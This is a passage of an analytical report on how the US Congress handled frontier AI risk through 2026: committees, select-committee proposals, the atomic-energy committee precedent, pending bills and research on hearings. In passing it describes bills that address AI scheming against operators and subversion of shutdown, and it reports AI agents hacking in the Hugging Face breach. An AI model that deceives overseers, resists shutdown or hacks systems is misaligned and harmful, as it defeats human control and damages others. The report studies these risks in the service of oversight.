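The harm from private briefings comes mostly from the lack of a record. A committee can question a witness in private, transcribe the session, and publish the transcript with anything dangerous removed. It can then ask the same witness about the rest in public, as Congress did in part with Huang. An informal chat in a senator's office is useful for learning the subject but a bad place to accept a company's promise, because nobody else can hold the company to it.

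### How the split among committees weakens follow-through

Neither a briefing nor a hearing settles who acts next. Senator Chris Van Hollen pointed out in a letter that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Congressional committees held four AI hearings in a single week of September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

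Spreading the work across committees has some benefits. The Banking Committee knows export controls, and a senator who is ignored by one chair can try another. But what one committee learns may never reach the next. For example, nobody on Commerce brought up Toner's testimony to Judiciary about Microsoft's safety board.

The committee that hears evidence of a problem may also lack jurisdiction over the bill to fix it. Hawley investigated OpenAI through a Homeland Security subcommittee, but a bill on developers' liability would probably go to Judiciary or Commerce. Grassley's whistleblower bill went to a committee he does not chair. When Obernolte and Trahan put forward their bipartisan draft in the House, Republican Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, the Miami Herald reported.

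One modest remedy is to share experts. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in 2023 that somebody had suggested a single body of specialists to advise agencies and committees, according to the Kiowa County Press. Van Hollen wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Sharing experts should meet less resistance than creating a new committee because it would take no bills away from existing ones, though a chair could still decline to act on the advice.

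### The proposals for a select committee

A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Many select committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas but cannot send a bill to the floor. The House China committee is one of these, so its members could raise loss of control over AI in June 2025 but could not mark up a bill about it.

Ruben Gallego, the Arizona Democrat who later questioned witnesses at Hawley's hearing, asked the Senate's leaders in September 2026 to create a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* sets out the most detailed plan, in which both parties would share the leadership and the committee would have subpoena power and produce "actionable legislative recommendations". Other committees would presumably still decide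 whether to take up the bills it recommended.

Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, one of the senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024, made a similar call on 29 September. He wanted a dedicated bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy, according to Keith (2026) in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

After the midterms, John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in a letter of 19 November to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up, but did not mention subpoenas or control over bills. The committee would "complement" the existing ones and keep attention on AI, and he hoped it would position Democrats as the party Americans trust. That last aim is hard to reconcile with the bipartisan leadership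 Gallego wanted, since Republicans have little reason to join a committee meant to make Democrats look good.

Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee to help develop legislation. He would also strengthen the existing committees' oversight. Schumer's spokesperson said he had been working on an AI agenda with incoming committee chairs for months. By late November, most Democratic senators had not publicly backed either man.

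House Democrats were also considering a select committee with subpoena power. Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California led the effort, and the party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. But winning over Democrats on committees that already oversee AI could be difficult, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

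Senators have the same reason to resist a new AI committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, had released her own principles for regulating AI. If she becomes chair, a new committee with power over AI bills would take that work from her just as she gained control of it. Senators also have practical reasons to resist, besides self-interest. Commerce has staff who know the government's standards agency, and a new panel would need time to catch up. Moving a single AI bill to that panel could also split a subject such as privacy or product liability between two committees.

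Creating a committee with real power over bills would require the votes of senators who would lose some of their own power to it. The proposals that avoid this conflict would create a committee that cannot pass legislation. Congress did once create a committee with this kind of power, for nuclear energy.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977

A year after the United States dropped the first atomic bombs, Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and a joint committee to oversee it. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from the same party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to legislate.

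Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to this committee. It sent matching bills to the House and Senate, which usually passed them with few changes. When the chambers disagreed, the negotiators came from the committee. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the agency's annual authorisation bills needed formal negotiations. A company or agency that disliked a bill therefore had few other places in Congress to oppose it.

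The power to legislate mattered even when the committee didn't use it. At first the agency had permanent authority to operate, and the committee was fairly passive. Congress began requiring authorisation for new construction projects in 1954, and by 1963 it required authorisation for everything the agency did. Because the agency now needed a bill from the same 18 people every year, it had good reason to consult them before making decisions. The committee also used these bills to start projects that the administration opposed.

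The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's other great advantage was its access to information. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", and other committees could not see much of the same material. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where they were, only when he joined the joint committee in 1971.

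### Why critics thought it too close to the industry

The committee's members all wanted to develop nuclear power. That made the committee effective, because it seldom split, but also a poor judge of whether nuclear power was safe. Symington was shocked by the committee's close ties to the agency and the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's expensive nuclear-ship programme.

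Commercial reactors made the problem worse. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which safety groups called a conflict of interest. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and other critics said it listened only to the nuclear lobby. The committee's exclusive control had kept out rival committees that might have asked harder questions. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the committee in August 1977.

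Lobbying was probably not the whole cause, since the members had believed in nuclear power from early on. An AI committee could develop a similar loyalty if its job included keeping America ahead in AI. Gallego's committee would study how to establish safeguards while the country remained the leader, so it would have both of the jobs that critics thought the nuclear agency should not combine. It would be safer to leave promoting AI to Commerce and assign a new committee only the risks.

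### How much of this would carry over to AI

The nuclear committee got its information from a government agency that Congress had created and could abolish. Private companies hold most of what Congress wants to know about frontier AI, so a modern "fully and currently informed" rule would have to bind OpenAI and Anthropic directly, or an agency with access to their records. Even then, the wording would not be enough to ensure effective oversight. Both intelligence committees have had the same phrase in their rules since the 1970s, yet the 9/11 Commission called intelligence oversight "dysfunctional" in 2004.

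Other members also deferred to the nuclear committee because few of them knew or cared much about the subject. By contrast, dozens of members have their own AI bills. When the 9/11 Commission proposed a joint intelligence committee modeled on the nuclear one, the idea was "a non-starter on Capitol Hill", according to Roll Call's *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas* (2005). Congressional leaders also rejected the fallback of letting the intelligence committees control spending.

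The Senate can create a select committee alone, but Van Hollen's joint committee would also need the House's approval. The nuclear committee's rights came from a statute, which made them harder for the executive branch to ignore. Giving an AI committee similar rights by statute would require President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

A workable compromise might be to fill a select committee with senior members of the committees that already handle AI. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar option for intelligence, and the nuclear committee regularly included members of Armed Services and Foreign Relations, who kept their other seats. Senators on the select committee could agree on one text and take it back to their own committees for a vote, so no committee would lose its authority over a bill. The arrangement would depend on senators with other committee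 duties attending regularly.

A dedicated committee would also take time to become effective. The nuclear committee was fairly passive for its first three years, despite all its legal powers. Hickenlooper gave the Democrats two years to show voters that they can deliver on AI safety, so a new committee that learned at the same pace would still be learning its role at the next presidential election.

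## What became of the bills on frontier AI risk

Congress does not seem to have passed a law aimed at frontier AI risk by December 2026. Only one such bill appears to have cleared a committee, and it would give legal status to an existing testing centre. Republican senators blocked two other bills in September 2026, when the sponsors tried to pass them quickly. Many sponsors of these bills had led or attended hearings on AI, but they mostly cited incidents when explaining their bills.

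### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the 2024 insiders' hearing, introduced their main bill on frontier risk on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department would have 90 days to set it up.

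The bill applies to AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. Developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

The department would gather data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which would be hard to observe in laboratory tests.

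The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers an AI system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, but also one that behaves "contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when asked for one would technically qualify. The breadth matters less because an incident triggers no penalty, but the department would have to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones for its figures to be useful.

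Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include a model's code, weights and training data. Nobody could release a covered model without meeting these requirements, and publishing an open model would count as a release. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The bill has no approval step and would not let the government stop a dangerous model, although the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described it as "testing and approval". A developer that took part and handed over its files could release a model that had done badly on every test. The department could still slow a release by asking for more information, since a developer that refused would face the daily fine.

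The bill might have covered the model behind the Hugging Face breach, even though OpenAI was using that model only internally. A company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start training, so the department would not have to wait for a release. However, OpenAI could have argued that a research model it never meant to sell was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The bill also sets no deadline for the department to test a model.

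Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. It would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill is mainly a way to get information from developers, with a penalty for refusing. Senators had no such power when they wrote to OpenAI in 2024. The main drawback is that a government store of every leading developer's weights would attract spies, and the bill sets no rules for protecting it.

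Neither the bill's text nor its sponsors' statements cite testimony. Senator Hawley called the risks "unchecked and underreported" in his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), where Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market. William Saunders and Helen Toner had told both senators much the same about OpenAI a year before, and their testimony may well have shaped the bill's details. But the senators had drafted their licensing framework before that hearing, so they needed little persuading that someone outside the companies should check AI models. They introduced the bill only 13 days after the chatbot hearing, but it contains nothing about children.

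Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill in September 2026. Their letter, which Solender quoted, argued that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. Blumenthal urged support for the bill again at Hawley's hearing two weeks later.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. The committee does not seem to have taken it up since, and its chair, Ted Cruz, was working on a different AI safety bill. The bill's text may still survive elsewhere, because a long draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes the GUARD Act and an evaluation programme with section headings almost identical to those in S. 2938.

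### Hawley's liability bills

Hawley had also wanted for some time to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. On 30 September 2025 he and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley asked why AI should be any different from a defective toy car that injures a child.

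A year later, Hawley applied the idea to hacking. He announced what became the AI Agent Accountability Act the day before his hearing on the Hugging Face breach. The day after the hearing, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill.

According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. Someone who knowingly operated an AI agent with reckless disregard for the damage its hacking might do would face criminal and civil liability. So would a developer that knew or should have known its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The federal and state attorneys general could prosecute.

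Hawley had described the part covering developers as a rule against reckless design, but "should have known" is a tougher standard than recklessness. That standard would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that its staff had misunderstood the warning signs in May 2026. OpenAI knew its agents could hack because it was testing their hacking skills, so the dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable.

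The criminal penalties are harder to defend. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, which is a severe punishment for overlooking something they should have known. Companies also build hacking agents for customers who want their own defences tested. These companies would know what their agents could do, so their liability would depend largely on what a court considered a reasonable precaution.

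The day before the hearing, Hawley said that his bill would apply hacking penalties to AI companies. One witness, the law professor Paul Ohm, suggested amending the same hacking law, but the hearing cannot have inspired the bill, since Hawley had already announced it, and mainly served to advertise it.

### Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*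 that the department would have Cabinet rank.

Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this bill would let the government stop a model. But a permanent ban needs a precise definition, and this bill's definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI models already exceed people at some cognitive tasks, so a court would have to decide how many such tasks meet the definition. The second part is closer to the real danger, but a regulator might not be able to tell that a model met it until after its developer had trained the model.

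Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence even more broadly. Their definition covers any system that works autonomously for long periods, matches people at most tasks and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. That breadth does little harm in their bill, which would only have the Energy Department study the subject, but it would do a lot of harm in a bill that imposed prison sentences.

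Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti considered the ban unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it does not seem to have had a vote.

The usual objection to a pause is that China would not stop. Sanders replied that both countries would have to agree, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. The comparison supports negotiating, but the bill would start its pause without waiting for China, whereas Reagan did not give up American missiles first and hope that the Soviet Union would follow.

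### The two bills that Republicans blocked

Two senators tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried on 16 September 2026 with his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but the company would decide when to use it.

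Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis", according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Instead, he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

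Paul had a fair point about the bill's breadth, although Kennedy could have addressed it by limiting the bill to the largest models, as Hawley and Blumenthal did with theirs. Paul's call for a study was less convincing, because he chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee and could have started one himself.

A stronger objection is that a shutdown button would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time, but its staff did not understand what they had seen in May, and a button helps only if someone knows when to use it. It also does little about open models, which a developer cannot recall.

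Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in the Senate on 29 September, but Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz probably objected both because he had long resisted heavy regulation of AI and because he was working on a rival bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate.

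Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the election. Thune could have given either bill ordinary floor time, where one objection would not have stopped it.

### The Senate talks and Cantwell's framework

The bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating had the best chance of reaching the floor, because Thune, the majority leader, was helping to write it. In mid-September senators were considering a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override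 state AI laws.

As written, this draft was stronger than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because it would have let the government act on what it learned. But it would also have overridden the state laws, including California's SB 53 and the rules for certifying independent AI evaluators that the state added in September 2026. The draft would not be worth losing those laws if the commerce secretary rarely asked for proof, and Trump, who opposed AI regulation, would choose the secretary.

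Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the election. The negotiators do not seem to have introduced a bill since.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, published her own framework in October. It addresses "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and includes a federal role in testing. Cantwell had already argued for federal testing at the telecommunications hearing in July, so in this case a hearing shows her position developing, though she cited the Hugging Face breach. Her framework is a set of principles with no legal text to vote on, but it could matter a good deal if she becomes the committee's chair in January.

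### The testing centre and the other House bills

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill that would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law. An administration could currently close the centre without asking Congress. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Money was the main difficulty. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the $10 million or less that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chair,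 Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Congress would still have to approve the actual funding separately each year.

This bill is the one most plausibly linked to the hearings on frontier risk. Jack Clark and Logan Graham of Anthropic told House committees in 2025 that the centre should have permanent legal status. Obernolte's amendment also matched the top of the range that Yusuf Mahmood had requested from the China committee in April 2026. But Obernolte sat on neither panel, and AI companies can lobby for such a bill without any hearing, so the testimony may have made little difference.

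The bill was also the easiest to agree on, because it preserves an existing office, and giving that office legal status would not by itself require any company to submit a model. The House does not seem to have voted on it.

The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's broader bill with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, was more contentious. Their earlier draft combined the testing centre with safety rules for frontier models and would have overridden many state laws. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked the China committee's witnesses about AI that designs its own successors, worked with the Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill requiring a human-operated kill switch. His concern seems to have outlasted the hearing, though he may have had it beforehand. On the day Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat floated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue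 developers.

None of these bills could advance without the Republican leadership's support. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in mid-September that the House would not act on AI before its six-week election recess, and warned against stifling American innovation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an AI safety accord with Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the promises as internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

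The accord has some substance because it includes external audits, which Toner had asked Congress to support in 2024. Its weakness is enforcement, since it made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to Roll Call. An auditor whom the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. Consumer protection law might give the promises some force, because a company that advertised audits it never carried out could be deceiving its customers. But the administration, which preferred a voluntary accord, would control any federal case.

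The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, internal controls had already failed at one of the companies that signed.

The accord did not cause the bills to stall. Johnson had ruled out action two weeks before, Paul had blocked Kennedy's bill, and the Senate talks were in trouble by the morning of the signing. The accord also did not satisfy those who wanted a law. Hawley held his hearing the next day, and he and Murphy then introduced their bill. OpenAI itself told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members in recent weeks and wanted legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

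The accord probably mattered most to Republican leaders such as Johnson, who had joined Trump in the closed meeting with the executives. They could now cite it when asked what they were doing about AI. In that sense it substituted for a law, at least until the new Congress, though they had shown little sign of wanting one.

The companies' other voluntary steps that month were more concrete. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower development and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later, citing safety concerns, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps all came before the accord and Hawley's hearing.

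These pledges also led four subscribers to AI services to file a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever its merits, the case is a good argument for legislation, because companies that each obey the same statute do not need an agreement with their competitors. A statute would also bind companies that made no pledge. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, endorsed Amodei's essay without making one.

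### Bills, hearings and the evidence linking them

The stages below are the furthest that each proposal seems to have reached by December 2026.

| Bill or proposal | Linked hearing | Evidence for the link | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Insiders, September 2024 | Same two senators and similar concerns, but no citation of testimony | Referred to Senate Commerce, September 2025 |
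| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hugging Face breach, September 2026 | Hawley promoted it there but had announced it the day before | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | None, only a private briefing | Sanders was already preparing the bill | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | None clear | Kennedy attended the 2024 insiders' hearing, but asked about licensing and liability | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
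| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | None clear | Warner had spoken to OpenAI staff privately about the breach | Blocked in the Senate, 29 September 2026 |
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar's draft | None clear | Work began before the September 2026 hearing | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | Telecommunications, July 2026 | She called for federal testing there, citing the breach | Principles published, October 2026 |
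| Testing centre bill | House China committee, June 2025, and House Homeland Security, December 2025 | Anthropic's witnesses recommended it | Approved by House Science, June 2026 |
| Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill | House China committee, June 2025 | Moran had asked about AI that designs its successors | No known committee vote |
| FRONTIER Act | None clear | Its sponsors had been working on a broad AI framework | No known committee vote |
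| GUARD Act | Chatbots, September 2025 | Witnesses asked for its main measures, and six of the seven senators present became sponsors | On the Senate calendar, May 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Insiders, September 2024 | Three witnesses asked for such protection, though OpenAI's exit agreements were the main cause | Referred to the Senate health committee, May 2025 |

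## How to judge whether a hearing changed anything

Most bills on frontier AI have only a weak link to any hearing. But a hearing can matter without producing a bill, for instance by changing what a company does or what members worry about. It can also seem responsible for a change that had another cause. Political scientists have studied hearings for decades, and their research helps to tell these cases apart, although most of it concerns Congress and government agencies, not private companies.

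### Why committees hold hearings

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee routinely inspects a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and acts when they do. They argued, on theoretical grounds and without a statistical test, that members sensibly prefer fire alarms because inspecting an agency that has done nothing wrong takes time and earns little credit.

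Most hearings on frontier AI followed warnings from journalists, former employees, bereaved parents or the companies themselves. Relying on warnings works only if somebody can see the problem and is free to report it. Nobody outside OpenAI could see its agents' message board in May 2026, for example. Whistleblower protection and a duty to report incidents would produce the warnings that Congress lacks.

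Members also have selfish reasons to respond. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to voters and interest groups. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) treats oversight as both a symbol and a signal, so a hearing may still have had an effect even if its chair wanted publicity.

John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why an issue gets attention when it does. Kingdon interviewed about 250 people who worked on American health and transport policy, and described three largely separate processes. People come to see a situation as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work out policies. Politics changes through elections or shifts in the public mood. A new law becomes much more likely when the three coincide, a moment Kingdon called a policy window.

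In September 2026, Congress had a clear problem, the Hugging Face breach, and several bills that addressed it, but President Trump and Speaker Johnson opposed regulation. Kingdon's theory fits this well, but it is hard to prove wrong, since anyone can explain a failed bill afterwards by saying the policy window was closed.

Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argued in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995) that strict rules decide which committee handles a bill, but committees have more freedom to hold hearings that aren't about a bill. An ambitious chair can use that freedom to claim a new issue or to push a reluctant rival committee into acting. Hawley's investigation of OpenAI from a subcommittee on disaster management looks like an attempt to claim an issue. The chatbot bills may show a rival committee responding, since the Commerce Committee approved its own, milder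 bill a few months after Judiciary approved the GUARD Act. But Commerce had dealt with children's safety online for years, so it may have acted without any push from Judiciary.

### What research on witnesses found

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, compiles data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It sorts the witnesses by employer into 18 types, with government officials making up a quarter of them and people from think tanks and universities about 8%.

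Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with House hearings without one, taking account of the committee, the subject and the period. When there was no bill, committees invited larger shares of officials, researchers and company representatives. When there was a bill, they invited more witnesses, and more of them came from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues concluded that committees use hearings without a bill more to learn about a subject, and hearings on a bill more to find out who supports it.

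This is evidence against dismissing a hearing just because it had no bill. But the comparison left out hearings that the researchers classed as oversight or investigation, so it may not apply to Hawley's investigations.

Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical each witness's testimony was by counting words associated with reasoning and evidence. In testimony of average length, roughly 1,900 words, officials used about 32 more of these words than ordinary citizens did, a modest difference. The word count also doesn't measure whether a statement is true. A parent reading out a chatbot's messages might score poorly while giving senators something much easier to check than an expert's forecast.

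Ban and colleagues' most useful finding for AI concerns the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until Republicans closed it in 1995. They compared the two House committees that had relied on it most, Science and Energy and Commerce, with the rest. After the closure, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% in those two committees relative to the others. The office's staff had helped committees find such experts, which may explain why the two committees did not make up for its loss by relying more on outside experts.

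House leaders now look to the same two committees for much of the chamber's AI legislation. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues that Congress should rebuild its technical staff. The study supports this, though two committees are a small sample and Congress cut committee staff at the same time.

### What research on grandstanding found

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park studied just over a million statements that members made at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Trained online workers compared pairs of short passages and chose the one that was more opinionated and less focused on finding facts. Park used their choices to score 3,000 passages, then trained a statistical model to score the rest from 0 to 100. On passages the model had not seen, its scores correlated at 0.70 with those based on the workers' choices, which is good but leaves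 many errors in individual cases.

Members grandstanded more when their party was in the minority. The same member's grandstanding score was about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's party did not control the House, and about 1.3 points higher when it did. Both effects are small. Chairs' statements scored about 4.4 points lower than other members', after adjusting for other factors. Park attributes the pattern to members making speeches when they cannot pass bills.

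That explanation suggests that Democrats had an unusually strong incentive to grandstand about AI in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. It also suggests that Hawley, as a chair, should have grandstanded less. But his subcommittee on disaster management had little power over AI bills, so he may have had the same incentive. These are guesses, because Park studied the House, and an average is weak evidence about one senator.

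Park's scores show who grandstands more, but they don't measure how much of a hearing is grandstanding. Her definition is also broad enough to include praising or denouncing somebody and taking a position on a policy, so Hawley's "if you break it, you pay for it" would count, even though he put the idea into a bill. Park herself writes that grandstanding can be a useful way to tell voters how to see an issue.

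### Six effects and how to trace them

A hearing can have at least six kinds of effect, and a success on one says little about the others.

| Possible effect | Evidence that the hearing caused it |
|---|---|
| New information on the record | The fact appears first in testimony or written answers, not in earlier reports or lawsuits |
| Change in what members say | Members who attended begin to raise a witness's point, and similar members who were absent do not |
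| Bills introduced | The text adopts a witness's proposal that earlier drafts lacked |
| Committee and floor votes | Members change their position and give the testimony as a reason |
| Agency action | The agency starts something new and cites the hearing, or promised it there |
| Company conduct | The company makes a change it had not already promised, and its records link the decision to the hearing |

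Dates alone rule out many claims that a hearing caused a change. The Federal Trade Commission opened its chatbot inquiry five days before the September 2025 hearing, so the testimony cannot have prompted it. But a company may act early because it knows a hearing is coming, as OpenAI perhaps did when it strengthened its safety committee the day before the insiders testified. The relevant date is therefore when the company first learned of the hearing.

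There is good evidence that hearings can influence agencies. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* found that oversight hearings have a "sizeable impact" on what agencies do. This may not apply to AI companies. An agency gets its money and powers from Congress and has to come back every year, whereas OpenAI has little to lose from annoying a committee unless a law or a subpoena seems likely.

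### The test applied to four hearings

| Effect | Insiders, September 2024 | China committee, June 2025 | Chatbots, September 2025 | Hugging Face breach, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Yes, especially on OpenAI's security | A little, such as how long tests for hidden behaviour take | Some, though lawsuits covered much of it | Some, though outside investigators had published a report in August |
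| What members say | No clear change | No clear change, since members raised the risk themselves | Probably, since Durbin said families' stories had moved senators | No clear change, since the alarm came first |
| Bills | Possible influence on details | Weak link to the testing centre bill | Strong link to the GUARD Act | Weak link, since Hawley had already announced his bill |
| Votes | None linked | Weak link to a House committee's vote | Probable influence on a unanimous committee vote | None linked |
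| Agency action | None known | None known | None known, and the federal inquiry came first | None known |
| Company conduct | Possible influence on OpenAI's safety committee | None known | Possible influence on Character.AI and on OpenAI's timing | None known, and OpenAI's main changes came first |

The chatbot hearing did best, and the GUARD Act's sponsor list gives a rough check on the link between the hearing and the bill. Six of the seven senators who attended became sponsors, compared with 14 of the other 93, or 15%. Some of that gap must exist because senators who already cared about chatbots were more likely to attend. A fairer comparison would be with the Judiciary Committee members who did not attend.

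The committee's vote is less informative than the list of sponsors. All 22 members supported the bill, including 15 who had not attended the hearing, so attendance was not necessary for their support. The absent members may still have watched the parents on television or heard about them from colleagues.

The insiders' hearing did well at producing new information but had little other visible effect. That was partly the committee's fault, because there is no sign that the senators followed up with OpenAI on Saunders's claims about security. New information is much more likely to have an effect if a particular member or aide is responsible for pursuing it.

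"None known" may also mean that nobody outside the company has the evidence. If OpenAI's executives changed a test because they feared a senator's question, the proof would be in its internal emails. The table is therefore more reliable for bills and votes than for company conduct.

### What drew Congress's attention in 2026

Members of Congress talked about AI risk far more in September 2026 than they had before. Hawley's hearing cannot have started the increase, because it took place on the last day of the month. Earlier hearings may have prepared some members, but there are several other possible explanations.

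The agents' break-ins were probably the most important factor. Members of both parties had asked OpenAI for information before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking when they asked for a vote. The break-ins also best explain what members wanted, such as liability for agents' actions and better incident reporting.

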